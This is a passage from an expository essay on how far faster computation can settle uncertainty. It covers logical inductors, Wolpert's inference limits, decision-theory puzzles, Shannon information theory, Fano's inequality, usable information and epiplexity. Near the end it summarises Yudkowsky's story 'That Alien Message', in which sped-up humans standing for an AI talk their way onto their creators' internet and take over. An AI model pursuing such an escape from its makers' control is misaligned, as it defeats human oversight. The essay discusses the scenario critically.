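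A program could eventually get the theorems right by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when a proof arrives. A logical inductor has to do better before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and let φₙ be the sentence that it does so on input n. Running the program on input n proves φₙ, but this might take one day for φ₁, ten for φ₂, a hundred for φ₃ and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor gives φₙ on day n, approaches 1 for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down. For large enough n, the inductor is therefore nearly sure of φₙ by day n, however far off the proof is. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

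Where the traders can find no pattern, the inductor's prices settle on frequencies. Let φₙ now be the sentence that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so quickly with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. Suppose also that no method open to the traders can pick out positions where 7 turns up more or less than a tenth of the time. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1. The same holds for the other nine values, and the ten prices for each position add up to nearly 1. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the digits of pi are this hard to predict. Under that assumption, the inductor arrives at the one-in-ten probability that Good found natural but his own theory ruled out. The price stays near 0.1 until the deductive process reaches the digit, then goes to 0 or 1.

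Another theorem applies to Antihydra, the six-state machine that almost certainly runs forever. If it does, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that Antihydra halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. If the axioms can't prove that Antihydra runs forever, the probability that it ever halts stays above 0, so the inductor never becomes certain that it won't.

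### What a faster inductor gains

An inductor with a speed-up of S finishes each day's work S times faster, so it reaches every stage of this process earlier. How many more days' work it completes by a deadline depends on how quickly the work grows from one day to the next. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The search seems to need a lot of computation, though. To test a list of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false for the sentences that the pool trades, and each additional sentence doubles the number of combinations. If the work doubled each day, a million-fold speed-up would let the inductor complete about 20 more days' work by the same deadline.

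An earlier proposal had the same limitation. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) showed in *Inductive Coherence* how a reasoner could pick up certain patterns "not much later" than a polynomial-time program that finds them. They noted that "later" refers to the round of calculation in which the reasoner picks up the pattern, and the running time of that round may be exponential or worse.

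The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If you set all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true for its first billion days, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from a finite number of mistakes. So meeting the criterion doesn't ensure that the reasoner's beliefs are sensible on any particular day.

A rule for how long to wait would be useful. Given a provable sentence and a tolerance, say 1 per cent, the rule would name a day after which the sentence's price stays above 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a rule for all provable sentences and all tolerances. If one could, a second program could determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it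 isn't, the price approaches a limit below a dollar, so for some tolerance it will be too low after the day the rule named, and the second program can conclude that no proof exists. But Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can tell which sentences are provable in a theory rich enough to describe arbitrary programs.

These theorems therefore give little support to the precomputation claim. They show that a computable reasoner can hold sensible probabilities for things it hasn't worked out, and that its uncertainty about every provable or refutable sentence converges to zero. They don't bound how much uncertainty remains after a year, even if the reasoner does a million years' worth of thinking in that year. Useful bounds might still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest further research on the trade-off between running time and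 speed of convergence.

A reasoner that prepares answers in advance also has to choose which questions to prepare for. The algorithm has no way to do this, and users can't direct it to a particular question such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations that has still influenced practical methods.

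### When the answer depends on the reasoner

An inductor would get some questions wrong even with unlimited computing time before the deadline. An engineer connects a lamp to a reasoner's output through a circuit. At 11 o'clock the reasoner must announce whether the lamp will be on at noon. The circuit switches the lamp off if the reasoner announces "on", and on if it announces "off". Whatever the reasoner announces will be wrong, even though it has the full wiring diagram and as much computing power as it likes. This applies the trick behind the halting problem and the time hierarchy theorem to a physical device.

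The engineer can predict the lamp by listening to the announcement at 11. A second reasoner can predict it by simulating the first, provided that its own answer doesn't affect the circuit. The first reasoner's only difficulty is that it has to answer before the event it is predicting, and that event depends on its answer. It isn't missing any facts, and the calculation is easy.

Logical inductors have to deal with sentences of this sort about their own prices. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy at 70 cents, because that price would make χₙ true, and sell at 90 cents, because that price would make it false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price, Pₙ(χₙ), approaches 0.8. On each day it ends up so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can find a profitable pattern in whether it falls just above or just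 below. Anyone with enough computing power can look up the exact price afterwards and see whether χₙ was true. But on day n itself, making the inductor faster moves its probability for χₙ closer to 0.8 rather than to 0 or 1.

The restriction to smooth orders makes this possible. If a trader could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any price from 80 cents up, no price would balance the market. Herbert Simon used Brouwer's theorem in a similar way in 1954 to show that a pollster can publish an election forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. Suppose each extra point in the forecast keeps some complacent supporters at home and lowers the candidate's result by a fifth of a point. If a forecast of 55 per cent leads to a result of 49, and one of 45 leads to 51, then a forecast of 50 leads to 50. The lamp has no such solution, because its response jumps from one extreme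 to the other.

### Wolpert's limits on inference

Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) extends this argument from computer programs to anything that observes, predicts or remembers. It treats all of these as "inference devices" that answer yes-or-no questions about the universe. In a complete history u of the universe, the device answers the question X(u) with Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity Γ(u) if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a question to which it answers yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

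Now let Γ be the opposite of the device's own answer, so that Γ(u) = −Y(u). To infer Γ, the device would need a question for which Y(u) = 1 exactly when −Y(u) = 1. Y(u) and −Y(u) can't both equal 1, so no such question exists. Every inference device therefore has at least one quantity it can't infer.

The proof doesn't rely on any law of physics or limit to computing power. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, points out that it would hold in a finite, classical universe with no chaos, and even for devices that could compute things no Turing machine can or send signals faster than light. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and velocity of every particle and could calculate the whole future. The proof refutes this idea in a limited sense, because an intellect that is part of the universe can't correctly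 answer the question "Will your answer to this question be something other than 'yes'?"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, thought it "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits what one can predict about it, and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. The theorem guarantees one unanswerable question per device, built out of the device's own answer. It doesn't show that such questions are common, so it leaves open how much a fast reasoner is limited in practice. The rust on a bridge doesn't depend on what a computer predicts about it, but share prices and elections can, because people read forecasts and act on them.

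Wolpert's account of knowledge doesn't require logical omniscience. An agent may know the product of two huge primes, which determines the primes, and still be unable to say what they are.

### Two reasoners who predict each other

The limits become tighter when two devices try to predict each other. Suppose Alice asks "Will Bob answer yes?" while Bob asks "Will Alice answer no?" Alice is right exactly when their answers match, and Bob is right exactly when they differ, so exactly one of them is right, however fast they think. Two devices therefore can't both predict each other reliably if each is free to take up any question, regardless of which one the other takes up. For devices that are right only with some probability, Wolpert also derives a limit on the two devices' chances of error that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

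A stronger kind of device could imitate others, as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program. Wolpert proves that no universe can contain more than one device of this stronger kind.

Counting steps shows that two programs can't both predict each other by complete simulation. Suppose program A runs a complete simulation of program B before it answers. A must take at least one step more than B, since it needs a step to read off the result. If B also runs a complete simulation of A, B must take at least one step more than A. Both can't be true, so at most one of the simulations finishes. If two equally fast reasoners each have ten seconds to decide, each would need all ten seconds just to simulate the other's decision, and that simulation would include the other simulating the first.

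If one of two reasoners is a million times faster, it can simulate the other's ten seconds of reasoning in ten microseconds and spend the rest of its time on its reply. The slower one cannot simulate the faster one in full. A reasoner's advantage in predicting others therefore depends on being faster than they are, and it disappears when they get the same speed-up. A reasoner that could forecast today's stock market by modelling every participant might do no better than anyone else once the other participants had computers like its own.

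Two equal reasoners can still learn something about each other without a full simulation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one method for programs that must choose whether to cooperate. Each program has a small chance, say 5 per cent, of cooperating outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. The simulated program may run a simulation of its own, but the chain has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each level, so it has about 20 levels on average. It ends when a program cooperates outright, and every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Programs can also search for a short proof about how the other will behave, which may take far fewer steps than running it.

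### Agent Simulates Predictor

The faster of two reasoners can even be at a disadvantage. Gary Drescher showed this in 2010 with a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Vladimir Slepnev published Drescher's variant on LessWrong in 2011 as "Agent Simulates Predictor".

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed which the agent will do. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

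| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The first agent can't work out what the predictor guessed, but knows that such guesses are right 99 per cent of the time. It treats its own choice as evidence about the guess, so it calculates an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both (1 per cent of $1,001,000 plus 99 per cent of $1,000). It therefore takes one box and will probably get $1,000,000.

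Now suppose that the agent reasons much faster and has a copy of the predictor's program. It runs the program and learns what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both either way.

The predictor is too slow to simulate this agent, but it knows that the agent will compute the guess and then choose whatever pays more. A few lines of reasoning like those in the last paragraph show that such an agent will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The fast agent runs its simulation, correctly finds that the box is empty, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. It has removed its logical uncertainty about the guess, but it gets $999,000 less than a slower agent that takes only the opaque box and is correctly predicted to do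 so.

Many philosophers would deny that the fast agent made a mistake. When it chooses, the contents of the box are fixed, and taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. David Lewis defended taking both boxes in the original puzzle on these grounds, and argued that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. An agent that follows Lewis's reasoning takes both boxes whether it is fast or slow, so it loses no money by being faster. The speed-up loses money for agents that would have taken one box while uncertain. But even someone who agrees with Lewis can accept that, before the predictor makes its guess, it would pay to become the kind of agent that takes one box.

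### Choosing a policy before computing

This suggests a remedy, which Wei Dai had proposed in a more general form in 2009 as updateless decision theory. Before doing its calculations, the agent should choose a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible result. If its policy is to compute the predictor's guess and then take whatever pays more, the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent earns $1,000. The agent therefore commits to taking one box whatever the calculation shows, which leads the predictor to fill the box and earns the agent $1,000,000. It can still simulate the predictor, but it doesn't let the result change its choice.

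An agent that keeps to the policy leaves behind $1,000 that it can see. If the predictor makes a mistake, the agent does worse, because it has to take a box it knows is empty and gets nothing. A designer can build a program that does this, but that doesn't settle the earlier dispute over whether doing it is rational.

A more technical difficulty is deciding when to choose a policy. Early in its reasoning, the agent may not understand the game or see that the predictor's guess depends on its policy. After too much reasoning, it already knows the guess, and its probabilities no longer reflect the connection between its policy and the guess. Nobody has a general rule for finding the right point in between. Scott Garrabrant listed this in 2017 as a major obstacle to basing a decision theory on logical inductors. An inductor's early prices can be arbitrarily bad, so an agent that fixes its policy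 on day 10 could choose a terrible one. Precomputation makes the problem worse, because a reasoner that works out everything it can in advance may have computed the predictor's guess long before it hears about the game.

To compare policies, the agent also has to ask what would happen if it did something it won't do. For a deterministic program, this means asking about a logical impossibility, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians had sensible answers to that question in 1993, before the theorem was proved, but logic alone now permits any answer, since everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical inductors handle such questions reasonably while the matter is still open, but they have no theorem showing this.

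Two agents of this kind each have a reason to fix their policy before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as a commitment race. Suppose two negotiators each demand a share of $100, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $100. A slow negotiator commits to demanding $80 without thinking about the other side. A fast one simulates the slow one, sees that it won't change its demand, and does best by asking for $20. The fast negotiator would have done better to commit to $80 first and let the other side find out. But if both reason this way and commit before looking, their demands total $160 and they get nothing.

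## Information theory: what calculation cannot supply

In most of the examples so far, the reasoner already had the information that determined the answer and only needed to work it out. Information theory deals with the opposite case, in which the reasoner can work out everything and still lacks a fact. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the theory in 1948 and applied it to secret codes in a second paper in 1949. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) notes in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* that the work on codes came first, since both papers grew out of a classified 1945 report on cryptography. Shannon asked what an enemy with unlimited time could learn from an intercepted message, which is nearly the same as asking what speed can settle.

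### Measuring missing facts in bits

Let A be a fact that the reasoner wants to know, such as which box in the council basement holds the drawings of the old bridge. If the possible values of A have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of A in bits is

H(A) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If each of 1,024 boxes is equally likely to be the right one, the entropy is 10 bits, and ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it if each rules out half of the remaining boxes. The girder that had an 80 per cent chance of holding has an entropy of about 0.72 bits.

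Let X be all the information the reasoner has. H(A|X) is the average entropy of A that remains after the reasoner has taken X fully into account. The mutual information, I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X), measures how much X reduces the uncertainty. A floor plan that narrows the search to 256 boxes reduces the entropy from 10 bits to 8, so it supplies 2 bits of information.

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Let B be the answer that the reasoner gives after any amount of thought. If B depends on A only through X, then I(A;B) ≤ I(A;X). Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a proof that takes two steps:

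1. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so someone who knows only B is at least as uncertain about A as someone who knows both B and X. In symbols, H(A|B) ≥ H(A|B,X).
2. The reasoner worked B out from X, so someone who already has X learns nothing more about A from B. This means that H(A|B,X) = H(A|X).

Together these give H(A|B) ≥ H(A|X), and subtracting both sides from H(A) gives the inequality. The speed-up S doesn't appear in the proof, so the limit is the same whether the reasoner answers at once or thinks for a million years first. Tossing coins along the way doesn't change the limit either. The proof does require that B depends on A only through X. If the reasoner sends someone down to the basement, it gets a new X and the limit rises.

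### From missing bits to mistakes

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano taught to students at MIT in 1952, turns this limit into a minimum error rate. If A has M equally likely values, then at any speed

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A;X) + 1) / log₂ M.

To see why, imagine an examiner who hears the reasoner's answer and wants to know the true value. Finding out whether the answer is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, the examiner needs at most another log₂ M bits to find the true value. So the examiner's remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M. By the data processing inequality, it is also at least log₂ M − I(A;X). Combining these bounds and rearranging gives Fano's result.

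With 1,024 boxes and 2 bits of information, the error rate is at least 1 − 3/10, or 70 per cent. How close the reasoner gets to this depends on the kind of information it has. If its 2 bits come from the floor plan, it has to guess among 256 boxes and will be wrong 99.6 per cent of the time. A clerk who names the right box 28.6 per cent of the time, and otherwise names a wrong one at random, also supplies 2 bits. A reasoner that accepts the clerk's answer will be wrong 71.4 per cent of the time, and a more exact form of Fano's inequality shows that no other 2 bits would give a lower error rate.

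A faster reasoner may need fewer observations, because it can plan them better. Scarlett and Cevher discuss pooled testing, in which a laboratory mixes several samples and tests the mixture. Suppose that exactly 2 of 1,000 blood samples are infected. Testing them one at a time could take nearly a thousand tests. If the laboratory instead starts with all the samples and repeatedly tests half of a group that must contain an infected one, it finds the first in at most ten tests and the second in at most ten more. But there are 499,500 possible pairs, and 18 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 262,144 of them, so no plan can guarantee success with fewer than 19 tests. Careful planning saves about 980 tests, but the laboratory still has to run 19 or 20.

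The same argument applies to test-time compute, the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) test 14 reasoning models and also consider a language model that can't look anything up. Its reasoning comes from its stored parameters, and its answer comes from that reasoning. The answer therefore can't contain more information about a fact than the parameters do, whether the model reasons at length or produces many answers and picks the most common one.

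Zhao and colleagues treat niche knowledge as a collection of "arbitrary facts", where each right answer is drawn at random from a list of candidates, independently of the others. If the training data contained nothing about a certain person's birthday, the model can only guess among 366 dates. They call this a worst case. Many real facts are related to others, as the rust on a bridge is to its age. The data processing inequality doesn't determine how large I(A;X) is, so people can accept it and still disagree about how much the reasoner's existing data reveal.

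### An ideal learner with unlimited computation

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does as well as any computable method could with the same data, apart from a fixed amount of extra error. It receives its observations as a string of bits and starts with every program that could produce such a string. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length, so simpler explanations count for more. After each observation, the predictor discards the programs that got that bit wrong and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest. No real computer can do this, partly because determining which programs will ever produce their next bit would require solving the halting problem.

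Even this predictor makes mistakes, and how many it can make depends on how complicated its environment is. Suppose the shortest program that produces the true string is L bits long. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−L) and the predictor never discards it, so the predictor gives the true string a probability of at least 2^(−L). That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each correct bit. The product would fall below 2^(−L) if too many of them were low, so only a limited number can be.

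Let the error on each bit be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct value. By this argument, the squared errors add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) × L, or about 0.35L, however long the string is. Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for environments that involve chance. His bound limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the true probabilities and the predictor's, where L is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

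This is good news for learning general laws. If 1,000 bits are enough to fully describe an environment, the squared errors will never add up to more than about 350, and the predictor will eventually be almost perfect. But the description has to include particular facts as well as laws. Suppose a council ledger records, for each of 10,000 bridges, whether a crew ever welded on a plate without filing a report. If the entries follow no pattern, they add about 10,000 bits to the description and raise the bound on the total squared error by about 3,500.

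A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the predictor will make more errors, but we can show that it does on average by considering all 2ⁿ possible ledgers of n entries. Take any predictor that guesses each entry after seeing the earlier ones. Among the ledgers that begin with the same earlier entries, exactly half continue with "yes" and half with "no", so any guess is wrong for half of them. This is true at every entry, so every predictor gets half the entries wrong on average, or 5,000 out of 10,000.

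A predictor that states probabilities instead of guessing still has squared errors that average at least a quarter per entry, or 2,500 in total, which is not far below Solomonoff's upper bound of 3,500. It can do better on some ledgers only by doing worse on others.

Real ledgers aren't drawn evenly from all the possibilities. Crews probably weld more plates onto old bridges near lorry depots, and a reasoner that knows this will get more than half the entries right. How many it can recover depends on how much pattern there is compared with how much is missing. We can't easily measure this for bridges, but we can for ciphers.

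### How much text determines a message

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), worked through a small example by hand. The cipher shifts every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet, so there are only 26 possible keys. The message came from a book opened at random and began "creases to", partway through the word "increases". With three letters of the encrypted text, four readings were still fairly probable. With four letters, two remained, and the wrong one was more probable, at 63 per cent to 37. The fifth letter left only the right one. A code-breaker with unlimited time and the same tables of letter frequencies would still have preferred the wrong reading after four letters.

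In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled list. There are 26! such lists, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the entropy of the key, H(K), is about 88.4 bits. To recover the key from the encrypted text alone, the code-breaker relies on the redundancy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely and unrelated to their neighbours, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In English each carries only about 1.5 bits, because readers can partly predict it from the letters before it. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy, D.

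A wrong key turns the encrypted text into something close to random letters. The chance that N random letters happen to form sensible English is about 2^(−3.2N), so the expected number of wrong keys that give a sensible reading is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N). This falls below 1 at about 28 letters, and by 40 letters it is about one in a trillion. Shannon called the crossing point the unicity distance:

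unicity distance = H(K) / D.

Shannon's own figure for simple substitution was about 27 letters. It came from a lower estimate of the redundancy and a correction for short messages, which don't use the whole scrambled alphabet. Experiments agreed fairly well, since 30 letters nearly always had a single solution while 20 usually had several. (The paper's introduction gives a rougher figure of 30, which relies on a slip that Diffie found in the 1945 version: the base-10 logarithm of 26! is about 27, not 20.)

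Beyond the unicity distance, the text normally determines the key, but finding it can still take too much work to be feasible. Ordinary computer text uses eight bits for each letter, which raises the redundancy to about 6.5 bits per letter. About 40 letters of English are then enough to determine a 256-bit key, provided that the cipher scrambles well. Yet even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer couldn't try all the keys in any reasonable time. Shannon treated the average work needed to find the key as a separate property of a cipher, and noted that ciphers with the same unicity distance can differ enormously in it. The historical ciphers that people broke with AI in 2026 were presumably already long enough to solve.

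When a text is shorter than the unicity distance, several readings remain possible, and a solver who works longer only finds more of them. Shannon applied this to claimed solutions of famous puzzles, such as the ciphers some people thought they had found in Shakespeare's plays. A solution that makes sense is trustworthy if the text is much longer than the unicity distance, but highly suspicious if the text is about the same length or shorter, because the solver may have read the solution into it. A faster reasoner can make this mistake more easily, since it can try more keys and will find more readings that look convincing.

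Senders can increase the amount of encrypted text a code-breaker needs by removing patterns from the message. Shannon suggested deleting most of the vowels before encrypting, since a reader can usually put them back. This cuts the redundancy by a factor of perhaps three or four, so a code-breaker needs three or four times as much text. In an artificial language with no redundancy, even unlimited encrypted text would not reveal the key.

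### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a random key that is as long as the message and that the sender uses only once. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again from A after Z. If an engineer encrypts a five-letter report on the bridge as XKUNL, the key QWJKT decrypts it to HOLDS, and the key SKMCT decrypts it to FAILS. Both keys were equally likely, and for every other five-letter word there is also a key that produces it.

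Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if the probability of every message stays the same after an enemy intercepts the encrypted text. The mutual information between the message and the encrypted text is then zero. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages, because every message must be able to produce the intercepted text, and each needs a different key to do so. A longer message doesn't help the enemy, since each new letter adds 4.7 bits of key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy.

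An enemy who already thinks that most old bridges hold can keep thinking so with the same confidence. Trying all 11.9 million keys would only produce a list of every five-letter string, which the enemy could have written before the engineer sent anything.

The one-time pad is unbreakable only if the key is random. Some senders have used a passage from a book as the key, and Shannon noted that code-breakers can usually solve these ciphers. The message and the key are then both English, which carries about 1.5 bits per letter, so together they carry about 3 bits, while each encrypted letter can carry up to 4.7. A long enough encrypted text therefore determines both. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern in the key would have thought that the information needed to read the message was missing. Many of the facts we call unknowable may also be recoverable by enough calculation, but this has to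 be shown for each kind of fact, because no amount of calculation can recover a message encrypted with a random key.

### When calculation makes information usable

All these results assume that the reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it has already worked out everything its data imply. Shannon's measure, like ordinary probability theory, assigns no uncertainty to a digit of pi. An encrypted message of a hundred letters likewise counts as containing the plain text, even if nobody will ever find the key. The theory therefore can't measure what a reasoner gains by being faster.

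Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this by defining information relative to a particular reasoner. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reasoner, such as all the programs that finish before its deadline. Each method looks at the data and gives a probability to every possible answer. Its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so a lower score is better. H_V(A|X) is the best score that any method in V can reach using the data, and H_V(A) is the best score without the data. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

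I_V(X→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise it can be much smaller. Suppose an intercepted message says whether a company will close a factory, and both outcomes are equally likely. The encrypted text determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. An analyst who can read English but can't break the cipher can't predict the answer any better with the text than without it, so the usable information is 0. Once a computer decrypts the message, the analyst can read the answer, and the usable information rises to 1 bit even though nobody gathered new data.

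Xu and colleagues therefore say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, describes processing as only making existing information more usable, which does not violate the inequality. The two accounts differ only in wording, since the inequality still holds for Shannon's mutual information.

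A speed-up adds methods to V, because some programs that used to miss the deadline now finish in time. The best score using the data therefore cannot get worse. For example, the engineer's reasoner moved from 60 per cent after hurried reasoning to 80 per cent after more careful reasoning.

### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and using no human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show how poorly classical measures of information describe what a limited reasoner learns. The rules and the learning procedure take up little space, while the trained network takes up megabytes. Someone who has only the rules can't play like AlphaZero, yet classical theory implies that the network contains hardly any more information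 than the short program that produced it, since anyone with enough computing power could rerun it.

Their alternative measure separates the patterns that a reasoner can learn from whatever still looks random to it. Fix a time limit, T. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible datasets X and finishes within T steps. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E means the average over the possible datasets. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second its time-bounded entropy. A long series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can state that every outcome is equally likely, but its entropy is high. A string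 that just alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

Both quantities can change with the time limit. Computers often use a generator to stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits that look random. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for programs limited to polynomial time, a secure generator's output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as truly random bits and almost no epiplexity. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

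They also tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to look at a random row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 updates. The first row completely determines the last, so by Shannon's measure there was nothing left to learn. The results differed greatly between rules:

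| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from how much training reduced the models' errors and how long it kept reducing them, so the values depend somewhat on the models they used. Still, the results for rule 54 show that a limited reasoner can learn a great deal from data generated by a few lines of code.

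AlphaZero supports the claim that speed removes logical uncertainty. The rules of chess determine how good every position is, and AlphaZero used a huge amount of computation to work out some of what they imply. It could produce as many games as it needed, and every game followed the real rules. A reasoner can also simulate a million rusty girders, but the simulated rust comes from the reasoner's assumptions, not from a real bridge.

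Results on usable information lead to the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues prove that if X is independent of A, the usable information X provides about A is zero for every set of methods V. Anything the reasoner calculates from X is also independent of A, so processing the data first doesn't help. When the data do bear on A, usable information still cannot exceed the mutual information I(A;X), whatever processing the reasoner does, as long as it can state the right odds for A without the data. More speed can bring the reasoner closer to that bound, but Fano's inequality still limits its accuracy even at the bound.

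Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both effects at once. They started with random rows of 32 cells, updated them four times by rule 30, and trained a model to predict the result with h of the starting cells hidden. The model had to work out which starting rows could have produced the data it was given. The computation needed grew exponentially with h, consistent with testing all 2^h possibilities. With enough computation, the model's average loss on the whole final row fell to h bits and no further. With three cells hidden, for example, eight starting rows were possible and 3 bits of uncertainty remained. A faster model would have reached that level sooner, but going lower would have required revealing the hidden cells.

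## Thought experiments: how much a fast mind could learn from few observations

With three starting cells hidden, we can calculate in advance that 3 bits of uncertainty will remain. Nobody can do the same calculation for a few seconds of ordinary video, because we don't know how much a picture reveals about the laws behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it reveals far more than people suppose. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates the idea.

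### The story and its moral

The story takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on one of our IQ tests. One day the stars start to brighten and dim, one star per second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers write the changes down as bits, and almost the whole planet tries to make sense of them:

1. The first three groups of 32 bits are nearly alike, so whoever sent the message can't have compressed it.
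2. After about four and a half hours the pattern roughly repeats, with a period of 512 groups. People therefore lay the groups out in rows of 512, like the points of a picture.
3. After a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, which make 256 rows, the flickering stops. Years of analysis leave two main theories. One treats the grid as a flat view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton.
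4. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict.
5. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the movements change over time, and physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens for the people who built it. Half a billion years pass on Earth during three alien days, a speed-up of about 60 billion times. The humans use the time to work out how the aliens think, talk their way onto the alien internet and take over.

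Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, and might do so from one frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time.

Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but this limit can still be very high. A single webcam frame of 640 by 480 points holds about 7 million raw bits, and a thousand bits that each ruled out half the possibilities would be enough to pick one theory out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

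The story's plot supports the power of pure thought less than its moral does. A planet full of geniuses spends ten years on the first grid without being able to decide between the two theories, then settles the question with two minutes of new data. The humans also get much of their power from reading the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments the humans couldn't have done. An early commenter on *That Alien Message* added that the humans can analyse the signals so well only because they grew up in a world full of other things to see.

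### Listing a hypothesis and having reason to believe it

A program that wrote out every possible formula in order of length would eventually reach the equations of general relativity without any observations. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry behind the theory about sixty years before Einstein used it. Listing a hypothesis is therefore limited by computing power, and a fast reasoner could do it before seeing any evidence. But having good reason to believe the hypothesis requires evidence that favours it over its rivals.

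Yudkowsky's claim falls somewhere between the two. He says general relativity would be under direct consideration, though perhaps behind Newton's theory. In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took this to mean that the frames themselves would make Newton's law of gravity very probable and general relativity fairly probable. Titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could type Newton's equation without deducing anything.

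According to titotal, two or three frames of an apple contain a good deal of information. If the apple turns slightly between frames, the marks near its centre shift more than those near its edge, which suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame reveals acceleration. Additional frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

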